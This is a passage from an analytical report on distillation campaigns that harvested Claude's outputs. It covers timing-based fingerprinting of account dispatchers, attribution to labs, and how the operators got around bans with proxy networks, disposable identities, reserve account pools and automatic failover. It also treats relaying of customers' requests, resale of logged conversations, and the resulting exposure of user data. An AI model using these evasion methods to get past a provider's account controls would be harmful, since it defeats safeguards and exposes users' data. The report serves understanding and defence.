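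A month later, in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar asked how much a provider could learn from only the time each request arrives and the time its answer ends. A harvester's software includes a dispatcher, the code that decides which account to use next. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and when one finishes, another soon starts, so the total hardly changes. With 40 independent customers, the total varies much more, from hardly any busy accounts to many at once.

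Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances of the individual accounts. For independent customers the ratio R is 1. For programs that are each busy a share b of the time and that choose among M accounts at random, where a is the average share of time that one account is busy,

R = (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a).

Eight programs that are each busy 80 percent of the time have 6.4 requests in progress on average. Over M = 40 accounts, this gives a = 0.16 and R = 0.2 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.24, so the variance of the total is about a quarter of what it would be if the accounts were unrelated.

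This version assumes an account never handles two requests at once. Khilar's own formula allows for overlaps by replacing a with b ÷ M, which gives about 0.2.

Khilar tested the method on a small server with 742 accounts, which belonged to simulated customers and simulated campaigns. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the software ranked all the others by how well their timing fit the campaign. For campaigns that chose accounts more or less at random, a true member outranked an unrelated account at least 92 percent of the time after 20 minutes. This fell to roughly 64 to 81 percent for campaigns that kept using one account until the server refused it. Khilar then planted simulated campaigns among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in the logs of Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. There, the method scored 94 percent or more on the easier kinds of campaign.

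The Chutes logs also contained a pattern that Khilar had not planted. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, nearly all to the same model. If customers had sent these requests independently, the counts would typically have varied by about 14 on either side of 187. A program was almost certainly distributing requests to the 46 accounts in turn. Khilar could not tell who ran it or whether they were doing anything wrong.

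This is a general weakness of timing evidence. Khilar's test included an honest company that spread its work over ten of its own accounts, and the software identified the company's accounts more reliably than any campaign's. If honest arrangements like this outnumber campaigns ten to one, and a provider searches by timing alone, ten out of eleven alarms will be for honest customers. The method can also miss a proxy service that only forwards requests from independent customers, because those requests are independently timed. The 20,000-account network carried at least some traffic of that kind.

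### Who was behind the accounts

Even perfect linking shows only that accounts have a common operator. When that operator is a proxy service, the lab is one of its customers, and Anthropic needs further evidence to identify the lab. Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

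Anthropic used metadata to trace the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers at the lab. In the Moonshot campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product roadmap.

The metadata is strong evidence about who sent the requests if it contained something like a researcher's username, but Anthropic hasn't said what it contained. The roadmap is weaker evidence, because AI companies release models so often that almost any campaign will come shortly before some company's launch. It is stronger if Anthropic had already identified MiniMax before the launch, but the post doesn't make clear whether it had.

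Traffic from a lab's employees also doesn't prove that the whole lab was involved. Interconnects guesses that a small team produced the DeepSeek traffic and that much of the company's training staff knew nothing about it. That is easy to believe for 150,000 exchanges, but a similar explanation is much harder to believe for MiniMax's 13 million.

Outsiders can't check any of this because Anthropic published totals, a description of its methods and one approximate prompt, but no logs, account records or addresses. For the dating-app operation in its September report, Anthropic listed web domains and a server address that other investigators can look up, but it gave no such list for the distillation cases in the same report. It may have good reasons, such as protecting customers whose stolen keys are involved or not showing harvesters how they were detected.

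Anthropic also has an interest in being believed. VentureBeat pointed out that the company had not named its industry partners and had tied the disclosure to its campaign for chip export controls. VentureBeat also thinks a court case would be difficult, so a court may never examine the evidence. It is unclear whether anyone holds copyright in a model's outputs, and Anthropic would have to pursue any breach of contract claim against companies abroad that had used proxies and false accounts.

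None of the three labs had publicly answered the accusations or replied to journalists when TechInformed reported on them in February. The Chinese government responded later, after American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, a model it released in July 2026. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary from a Georgetown University research center, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. Neither point addresses Anthropic's evidence about particular accounts.

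The US government has sided with Anthropic. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House alleged that Chinese campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, including all three from February, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the advisory also lists which American models each company targeted. The agencies may well have their own evidence, but Anthropic also passes its technical findings to the authorities, so some of the advisory's contents could have come from Anthropic.

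## The Alibaba campaign: what happened when a pool of accounts was banned

The largest harvesting campaign Anthropic has reported is one it attributes to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology group whose AI lab makes the Qwen models. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of the campaign's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts already held in reserve.

### The letter and the September report

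In a letter of 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of harvesting Claude's outputs. The letter was addressed to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee, which was about to hold a hearing on AI. Reuters published the main points two weeks later. The letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reports that the operators wanted Claude's skill at software engineering and at carrying out long tasks by itself.

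Alibaba had probably started earlier. The Next Web reported that the US security agencies' September advisory dates Alibaba's distillation of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 to late 2025. Anthropic's February post did not mention Alibaba, so Anthropic either had not yet traced that traffic or was not ready to name its source.

In its September report, Anthropic said the campaign made over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators added the same instruction to every request to extract the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Alibaba then used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also used Claude as a research assistant, for example to help build practice tasks for training its own models, so losing access would have deprived it of research help as well as training data.

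### Why the two counts can't be added

The September count also covers the last 36 of the letter's 45 days, from 1 May onwards. Adding the two figures therefore counts most of the letter's exchanges twice and gives about 180 million. If the letter's exchanges were spread evenly over the 45 days, the September count leaves out only the 5.8 million from the last nine days of April, and the total from 22 April to the end of July is about 157 million.

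Under the same assumption, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges would fall before 6 June. That leaves 128 million for the 56 days from the end of the period in the letter to the end of July, or about 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign grew to more than three times its earlier size, or Anthropic later found May traffic that it had not yet linked to Alibaba when it wrote to the senators. Both may be true, and without weekly figures nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the increase each explains. At the peak rate, Alibaba would have needed less than six days to match the 16 million exchanges of all three February campaigns.

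### How busy each account was

| Count | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

An account that makes 26 exchanges a day averages about one an hour, and no limit that a paying customer would accept could stop it. At 860 a day, an account sends a request every 100 seconds around the clock, so a cap of 100 a day would cut it off within three hours. To keep sending 3 million requests a day under that cap, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500.

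But a cap of 100 would also stop honest programmers, whose coding agents can make 860 requests in less than five hours. If Anthropic raised the cap to 1,000 for them, the average account would stay under it even on the campaign's busiest day. The hours look odder than the number of requests, if the requests really did continue all night, but even that is weak evidence because some businesses also run Claude overnight.

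The gap between 26 and 860 exchanges a day is also partly an effect of how Anthropic counted accounts. The 25,000 in the letter appear to include every account used over six weeks, even those that lasted a day, while the 3,500 were all active on the same day. Accounts would have averaged 26 exchanges a day only if all 25,000 had stayed open throughout. If instead about 3,500 were open at any one time and the operators kept replacing them, each would have lasted about six days and carried about 183 exchanges a day. That is seven times the simple average, but still ordinary use for a programmer.

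### The ban and the second pool

Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. The first held nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. An operator uses a disposable email address to confirm a registration and then abandons it. A virtual card is a card number issued without a physical card, and one customer can often have many. With these tools, an operator can give each account its own IP address, email and card, which removes some of the easiest signs that the accounts belong together. Anthropic still found the pool and banned it.

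Anthropic says Alibaba then "quickly shifted its traffic" to the second pool. It has not said when it imposed the ban, how long the shift took, or how large the second pool was. It is also unclear how the 5,000 accounts relate to the 25,000 in the letter. The others may have belonged to the second pool or to smaller ones, or Anthropic may have closed them earlier.

The shift may have happened without anyone deciding to make it. According to The Next Web, the September advisory says the operators' systems automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Websites use the same arrangement to stay online when a server fails, and software built this way handles a banned account like a failed server.

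Some of the accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a phone maker that develops its own AI models. Anthropic takes this as evidence that different organizations often use the same proxy networks. The overlap also suggests that Alibaba rented this pool, at least in part, from a service with other customers. Renting would make a reserve cheap to keep, because the service can sell the capacity to someone else until the lab needs it. A lab that builds its own spare accounts has to pay for them while they sit idle.

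Sharing also makes it harder to say how many exchanges belong to each lab, and Anthropic has not explained how it divided them.

### What a ban achieves when there is a reserve

At an assumed $30 per account, replacing the first pool with 5,000 new accounts would cost the operators $150,000, or about a tenth of a cent for each of the 151 million exchanges, which is negligible for a company of Alibaba's size. A ban hurts a campaign mainly by leaving it without working accounts for a time, and keeping accounts in reserve removes most of that delay. A ban also can't recover the exchanges that a lab has already saved.

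This is a good reason to find the whole operation before acting. Anthropic says it now tries to do so by attributing suspicious activity to an organization. An example with invented times shows how much difference waiting can make. A campaign sends 3 million exchanges a day through one pool of accounts and has a second pool that could handle as many. The operator needs ten days to build a new pool and starts only after a ban. Anthropic has found the first pool and needs four more days to find the second.

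If Anthropic bans the first pool immediately, the traffic moves to the second and the harvesting continues. Anthropic bans the second pool four days later, but by then the operator has nearly half of a replacement ready, so the campaign stops for only six days. If Anthropic instead waits and bans both pools on the fourth day, the operator has to start from nothing and the campaign stops for ten days. The lab collects 12 million exchanges during the first four days either way, because the second pool would have carried the traffic if the first had been banned. Banning both pools together then prevents 30 million exchanges, compared with 18 million if Anthropic bans them one at a time.

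More generally, if a new pool takes R days to build and the second pool takes W days to find, then

pause after separate bans = R − W (or zero, if W is larger than R),

pause after a joint ban = R.

So waiting gains W days, and as long as the reserve can carry everything, it costs nothing in additional harvesting.

That condition won't always hold. If the second pool is half the size of the first, an immediate ban may halve the traffic, and waiting would lose that reduction. An immediate ban can also help Anthropic find the second pool, because accounts that had been quiet start sending the campaign's usual requests soon afterward. Anthropic has not said whether it found Alibaba's second pool this way. And if some accounts run on stolen API keys, the real owners keep paying for the harvester's requests while Anthropic investigates. Anthropic could reasonably disable those keys at once, even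 if that warns the operator.

Even if Anthropic banned every account that Alibaba uses, Alibaba could rent others from the same proxy service the next morning, including accounts that had so far carried only DeepSeek's requests. Anthropic therefore has to find the service's accounts to interrupt the supply, though it still has to identify the lab to support a case for sanctions.

Even a thorough ban may not last. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that provided Claude to dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported regions, some of them connected to military institutions. It banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, its developers were using ordinary Claude subscriptions registered under new identities, and its customers were still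 reaching Claude through companies whose agreements prevented the customers' conversations from being stored.

The comparison with Alibaba is imperfect, because a platform for dozens of researchers needs few accounts and can replace them quickly. A campaign of 3 million exchanges a day needs thousands of accounts, which should take longer to replace unless a proxy service already has them. Anthropic has not reported how long any lab went without access after a ban, which would be a better measure of enforcement than the number of accounts closed.

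### Alibaba's response and the consequences

Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters when the letter became public in June, or to Bloomberg when the US agencies repeated the accusation in September. Chen and Zhang (2026) also received no answer from the company for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, their article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They instead quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, another Chinese company that Anthropic has since accused of training on Claude's outputs. Tian called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted, as China's Commerce Ministry later did, that distillation is common.

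In July, Alibaba banned employees from using Claude Code and told them to use its own programming tool, Qoder, according to The Standard's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool*. Researchers had alleged that Claude Code contained hidden code for detecting users in China or at Chinese AI labs. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* reported that Alibaba classified Claude Code as high-risk software and cited back-door risks. An Anthropic employee replied on X that the company had introduced the check in March as an experiment against unauthorized resellers and distillation, according to People Matters.

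The order suggests that Alibaba's staff had been using a product that Anthropic does not sell to them, so some of the traffic from Alibaba was probably ordinary programming. Anthropic describes its figure of 151 million as the scale of the distillation attacks, but it hasn't explained how it separated harvesting from everyday work.

Alibaba's American shares fell more than 3 percent on the day the letter became public. The Pentagon had already added the company to a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, two days before the letter. Alibaba sued to get off the list and denied any military affiliation.

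The affair could also affect Anthropic's value, since the company was preparing to go public. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert, said in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that it might make Anthropic look strategically important to the United States. But he thought investors would worry more about whether Anthropic can stay profitable if others can copy it.

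The first government restrictions after the letter came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, but Fable was generally available again by September.

Measures against Alibaba and the other accused companies moved more slowly. In June, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment to a defense bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies found to be improperly accessing American models' output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that companies stealing intellectual property could face sanctions. In their September advisory, the security agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek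 Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry.

Existing export controls don't fit this problem well. They can stop a company from shipping a chip or a copy of a model to China, but a harvester receives only the model's answers. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov. He pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to some uses of American technology through the cloud. It was still in committee in June. Such a law could let the government punish a lab, but officials would still have to prove which lab was behind accounts registered to other people.

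## Five labs that harvested through other people's conversations

Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, which gave Anthropic a fixed piece of text to look for. Five other Chinese labs collected Claude's answers using real users' ordinary work. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Xiaomi stored its customers' sessions and ran them through Claude later. SenseTime bought conversations that intermediaries had saved, and MiniMax set up a proxy service behind a shell company.

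Anthropic competes with these labs, and nearly everything public about the cases comes from its September report. The report gives totals and describes some of the conversations but includes no logs that an outsider could check.

### How Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer their customers

Anthropic says Moonshot silently sent Claude some of the questions customers had asked Kimi, Moonshot's family of models, and showed the customers Claude's replies. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, the vast majority to Claude Opus, through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

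Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. It isn't clear whether collecting training data was the main purpose or a by-product of giving customers better answers. Customers' payments to Moonshot helped cover the cost of both the answers and the training data.

Relaying also makes Kimi look better than it is. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that a user who judges a relayed answer is partly judging Claude, so anyone who wants to know what Kimi can do must first confirm which model wrote the answer. How much better Kimi looks depends on the share of its requests that Moonshot relayed, and Anthropic can't see the rest.

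DeepSeek was more selective. It searched incoming requests for text that identified a coding harness, a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code for a programmer. Claude Code is a harness, and some programmers use it with DeepSeek's models instead of Claude. DeepSeek tagged the users of these programs and sent requests from some of them to Claude Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain how DeepSeek chose among them. A lab would want coding sessions because they contain real projects and long sequences of steps, which are hard to invent. A request written in Claude Code probably also looks normal when it reaches Anthropic.

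Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026. That total covers the whole campaign, and the report doesn't give a separate count of relayed exchanges. Moonshot's total was over 23 million between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. The relaying Anthropic measured came to about 30,000 a day, so it may account for only a small part of Moonshot's harvesting.

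In February, Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which Nathan Lambert called barely enough for a serious experiment. DeepSeek's July total is much larger, so his objection no longer applies to the lab. If the July exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the other two labs, they came to between 120 and 300 billion tokens.

Both labs also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning from sessions they had stored. Anthropic said in September that it was introducing new defenses against this.

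Moonshot declined to comment on the allegations to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a question sent outside office hours, according to 林.

### Why relayed requests are hard to pick out

Moonshot's relayed traffic works out at

300,000 ÷ (5,380 × 10) ≈ 5.6 requests per account per day.

An office worker who asks Claude for help a few times a day might send that many. On the busiest day of the Alibaba campaign, the average account sent about 860. Any limit low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would make Claude useless to nearly everyone who pays for it.

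The figure is an average, though, and the accounts may have been busier. If the proxy service replaced its accounts every day, only 538 were open at a time and each sent about 56 requests a day, which is still unremarkable. The accounts may also have carried requests from the service's other customers, which Anthropic would not have counted here.

Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts DeepSeek used, but they were probably much busier than Moonshot's. At Moonshot's rate of 5.6 requests per account per day, DeepSeek's July total would have required about 155,000 accounts, six times as many as Anthropic reported for Alibaba in June.

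Looking for repetition doesn't help much either. Anthropic caught some of the February harvesting because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. Relayed requests come from thousands of people who have never met and who want different things. One asks for a wedding speech in Chinese, the next for the cause of a database error. The batch test by Liu and colleagues raises an alarm when requests resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary traffic, and these mostly don't. (Kimi's customers aren't a random sample of Claude's, so a careful test might still find more Chinese text than usual. It would find the same thing in the traffic of an honest company in Singapore.)

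A single account could still look odd if one person seemed to be writing a wedding speech, repairing a database and studying for a nursing exam. But this evidence builds up slowly on an account that sends few requests. Six requests give a provider 15 pairs to compare for signs of different authors, while 860 requests give it nearly 370,000.

Timing evidence is weaker here too, because a relay has to forward each question more or less as soon as a customer asks it.

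Harvesting through a relay is hard to detect because relaying is a normal way to use Claude. Thousands of honest companies build products that send a customer's question to Claude through the API and display the answer. A harvester's relay operates without permission, hides its identity and keeps the replies to train a competing model. These differences don't show in the text of an individual question, such as one about a wedding speech.

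The harvesting does show in how the accounts are organized. An honest company that forwards 30,000 requests a day opens one account and asks Anthropic for a higher limit. It has no reason to spread the requests over 5,380 accounts in other people's names. So links between accounts, such as shared cards and addresses, matter more here than the content of the requests.

To follow those links, Anthropic needs a few suspicious accounts to start from, and it can seldom identify them from relayed questions. The labs also used Claude for some of the work of cleaning the conversations they had collected, sorting them and extracting the reasoning. Those requests look much more like harvesting, so they may have exposed some accounts. Anthropic hasn't said whether it found the relays by working backwards from those requests.

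### Xiaomi's stored sessions

Unlike Moonshot, Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, and Anthropic found no sign that it served them Claude's replies. Xiaomi saved the full sessions, many of them from coding harnesses, and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April 2026, or about 13 per account per day.

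For a lab, this has some advantages over relaying. Nobody was waiting for the answer, so Xiaomi could choose the most useful sessions and discard the rest. It could also compare its own model's reply to each request with Claude's to see where MiMo fell short. If Anthropic banned an account halfway through, Xiaomi could run the session again on another one.

The disadvantage is that the lab, not the customer, decides when each request goes out. A program that works through a folder of saved sessions will probably leave the kind of timing pattern that Khilar's software checks for, even if the questions vary.

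Besides having Claude answer old questions, Xiaomi had it rebuild the programming environments that customers had been working in, so that a model in training could attempt the same tasks. Claude also turned long conversations into cleaner examples, judged the quality of answers, and wrote new conversations in which it played both the developer and the model. Xiaomi thus used the customers' sessions to produce a much larger set of exercises, so the count of 400,000 requests may understate the sessions' value.

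Anthropic says that Xiaomi "may have" launched the free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to attract developers from around the world and keep their sessions. Xiaomi extended the trial and began most of the harvesting just as the trial was ending. The timing fits such a plan, but it also fits a company that ran an ordinary promotion and then noticed how much useful data it had. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim than Anthropic's.

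### SenseTime's purchases and MiniMax's shell company

SenseTime trained partly on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, so it didn't have to send the original requests itself. The users in those conversations had reached Claude through intermediaries, such as third-party apps and routing services (which give developers access to many companies' models through one connection). The intermediaries logged the conversations and sold them. Some transfer stations also log and sell their customers' sessions, often without the customers' knowledge.

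SenseTime did use Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts, and to start and monitor training runs. This may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases, since a request for such software would reveal a good deal about its purpose. A buyer who wrote the code without Claude would leave no trace in Anthropic's records, so there may well be other buyers.

Anthropic says MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company that has no obvious connection to the lab and does not disclose who owns it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training.

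The choice of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. Customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and cheaply, so a reseller interested only in profit might stock the same American ones. The hidden ownership is stronger evidence, because MiniMax would be selling its competitors' products to people who don't know they are dealing with MiniMax. But resale also makes money, and a lab might hide it because it breaks Anthropic's rules. Anthropic hasn't published how many conversations passed through the service or any evidence that a MiniMax model trained on them. It also hasn't named the shell company, so customers who don't want to share their work with MiniMax can't avoid the service.

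If Anthropic is right about the purpose, a front company saves a lab money and work. Its customers supply the questions and pay for the answers, whereas a lab that runs its own harvesting campaign has to pay for accounts and tokens and think of questions to ask.

### Why banning an account can't recall a conversation

Suppose a programmer uses a transfer station on Monday to have Claude repair a payment system, and the station's server saves a copy of the session. On Tuesday, Anthropic identifies and bans the account that carried the session. The station can no longer send requests through that account, but it still has the copy as a text file on its own disk and can read it without any access to Anthropic.

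On Wednesday, the station sells the file to a data vendor along with 100,000 others. The vendor sells the collection to one lab and, a month later, to another. Neither lab logged in to Claude to get the data, so Anthropic has no account of theirs to ban. If a court later ordered everyone in the chain to delete the file, that wouldn't change the models already trained on it.

A ban therefore affects only what the station can collect afterward. The number of new conversations it can save each week is

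accounts opened that week × exchanges per account before closure.

If a station opens 100 accounts a week and each carries 1,000 exchanges before Anthropic closes it, the station adds 100,000 exchanges to its archive every week. If Anthropic closes each account after 200 exchanges, the station adds 20,000 a week unless it opens more accounts to compensate, and it can still sell the exchanges it saved earlier.

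Anthropic can also make each conversation worth less to a buyer. Claude now summarizes its reasoning before it responds, so a saved transcript normally lacks the full trace.

The apps and routing services that sold conversations to vendors may be a better target than the transfer stations. Some of them are probably ordinary, identifiable businesses with valid contracts. Anthropic can forbid them to sell logs and cut off any that do. A company whose product depends on Claude has much more to lose from a ban than a reseller with many spare accounts.

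Another possibility is for Anthropic to become a customer of the resellers. Say a station has 500 accounts and picks one at random for each request. Anthropic could buy access, send 1,000 requests that each contain a different made-up word, and then search its own records for those words. The number of different accounts it could expect to find is

500 × (1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 432.

Anthropic could then ban most of the pool at once, without guessing which accounts belong together. But it would find fewer accounts if the station kept each customer on the same account for hours, and it couldn't find accounts whose agreements prevent Anthropic from storing their text. Anthropic has not said whether it does this.

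The same method could show whether a question typed into Kimi reaches Claude. People without access to Anthropic's records could instead use the test by Miao and colleagues, though it would work less well on Kimi if Moonshot relayed only some requests.

### What happened to the users' data

If Anthropic is right, customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek gave their information, some of it extremely sensitive, to one company, and it reached at least one other without their being told.

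A Kimi user who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. Moonshot forwarded the data to Claude. The person under surveillance wasn't a customer of either company.

In another case, an engineer was using Kimi to build an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. The requests included internal code from several major companies, along with credentials that still worked. Those companies would need to change the credentials, but they had no way of knowing that anyone else had seen them.

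Moonshot sent its requests through a proxy network, whose operator could have kept a copy of this material. Some operators sell what they keep, so the engineer's credentials could now be in a collection of training data. Anthropic reports no evidence of this, but couldn't easily detect it.

Xiaomi's stored sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic found no indication that the data of people in the US was exposed.

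Anthropic is less certain about consent than some of its wording suggests. It describes the relaying as silent and says labs did it without their users' knowledge or permission, but in its account of the Moonshot case it says it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified customers. It also considers the labs' practices "likely inconsistent" with privacy laws and with their own terms of service, but doesn't name the laws or quote the terms. A vague clause about "service partners" might technically cover some of the relaying.

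林 recommends that companies using these services ask the supplier which firms process a request, when it switches to another model, and where it stores the data. These are sensible questions, but a supplier that hides a relay from its customers may also lie about it. 林's advice to remove working passwords and keys before testing any such service is safer.

The allegations about user data seem to have worried the Chinese authorities more than those about harvesting. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American security agencies' claims about distillation as groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Less than two weeks later, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data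 Leaks to Anthropic*, in The Information, cited people with knowledge of the matter as saying that China's internet regulator was investigating both labs.

Officials visited the two companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how serious the leak was, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of Western reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The government feared that the American side could see military, police and company data. ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026) adds that the authorities are examining whether the labs broke China's data transfer rules.

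The investigation doesn't confirm Anthropic's account, but it suggests that the regulator found the account credible enough to check. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation does not focus on Alibaba's much larger campaign. That fits a regulator concerned with Chinese data leaving the country rather than with how Chinese labs obtain their training data.

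This could discourage relaying more effectively than Anthropic's bans do. When Anthropic closes a relay's accounts, the lab can answer with its own model until it finds new accounts, and the customer may never notice. A penalty from Beijing would be harder to work around. But it would give labs no reason to stop buying conversations from vendors, especially if the people in those conversations live outside China.

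## Who may hold a Claude account and how identity is checked

Anthropic's own rules apply much earlier, when someone opens an account. They bar people in certain locations and companies with certain owners, and they forbid everyone else to resell Claude or train a competing model on its outputs. Proxy services exist because of these rules, and Anthropic can enforce each rule only as well as it can check compliance.

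### Location and ownership

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists the countries where people may use Claude. In April 2026, it included Singapore, Japan, Taiwan and Ukraine, but not China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus or Iran. Because the list names only permitted countries, Anthropic can exclude a country, such as Ethiopia, without mentioning it. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude.ai was only for customers "physically located" in a supported region. Read literally, this allows a Chinese citizen living in Auckland to use Claude.ai and bars anyone visiting Shanghai, including a New Zealander on a business trip.

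A company in a supported region can still be barred from Claude because of its ownership. Chinese firms used to reach Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on any organization controlled through its ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The ban includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a region.

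The word "control" matters when there are several layers of ownership. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Tokyo software firm. The Beijing company's indirect share of the firm is 36 percent, which is under the threshold. But the Beijing company can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the firm's other owners, so the Beijing company controls the firm and the ban should cover it.

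Anthropic's main reason for the ban was that China can legally compel companies to share data or help its intelligence services, wherever their offices are. It also mentioned distillation, more than five months before it publicly accused any lab. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms that could be affected. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

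The rule caused some confusion a year later. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that organizations controlled from Russia would lose access on 12 November, including through cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) replied that the rule dated from the previous year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes an updated policy that took effect on 12 November, so Anthropic probably revised the text and kept the rule.

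### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, allow a customer to build Claude into a product for its own users, but not to resell Claude without Anthropic's approval, train a competing model with it, or help anyone else do so. The terms clearly allow an accounting assistant built on Claude but not a transfer station that sells bare API access. A general chat app that adds little to Claude falls between the two, and the terms don't define the boundary.

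Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) govern personal accounts. Users must be at least 18 and may not share their login, let anyone else use the account, or resell access. They also may not use Claude through a bot or script, except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it. Claude Code is presumably permitted because it is Anthropic's own product. A programmer who connects a subscription to another company's coding tool needs permission, even if nobody else uses the account. A transfer station that runs one subscription through its server for several customers breaks the rules on account sharing, resale and automated access.

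These terms are unlikely to deter a lab in Beijing that reaches Claude through other people's accounts. They are more useful as grounds for acting quickly. Anthropic can suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules, which is much less than it would have to prove in court. It also gives customers its rights in Claude's answers only if they comply with the terms, though it may not have any such rights.

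The regional rule is especially useful because Anthropic can enforce it without showing what a user intended. In its September report, Anthropic described researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins. Anthropic's biological classifier had let most of the work through because the same research could produce painkillers or weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules.

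### From sign-up to a ban

App stores can hide the Claude app in unsupported regions, so someone in Moscow may not find it. Anthropic's 2025 help pages also told customers to pay with a card whose billing address was in a supported country and matched the card's country of origin. These checks deter casual users, but a proxy service has suppliers for foreign cards and phone numbers, so its accounts usually get through.

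Anthropic can require API customers to buy credits in advance. Their accounts start with low limits that rise as they spend more, so a new account can't carry a lab's full workload on its first day. After that, Anthropic watches for signs that someone is reselling access or using the account from a country such as China, Russia or Iran. If it finds any, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide proof.

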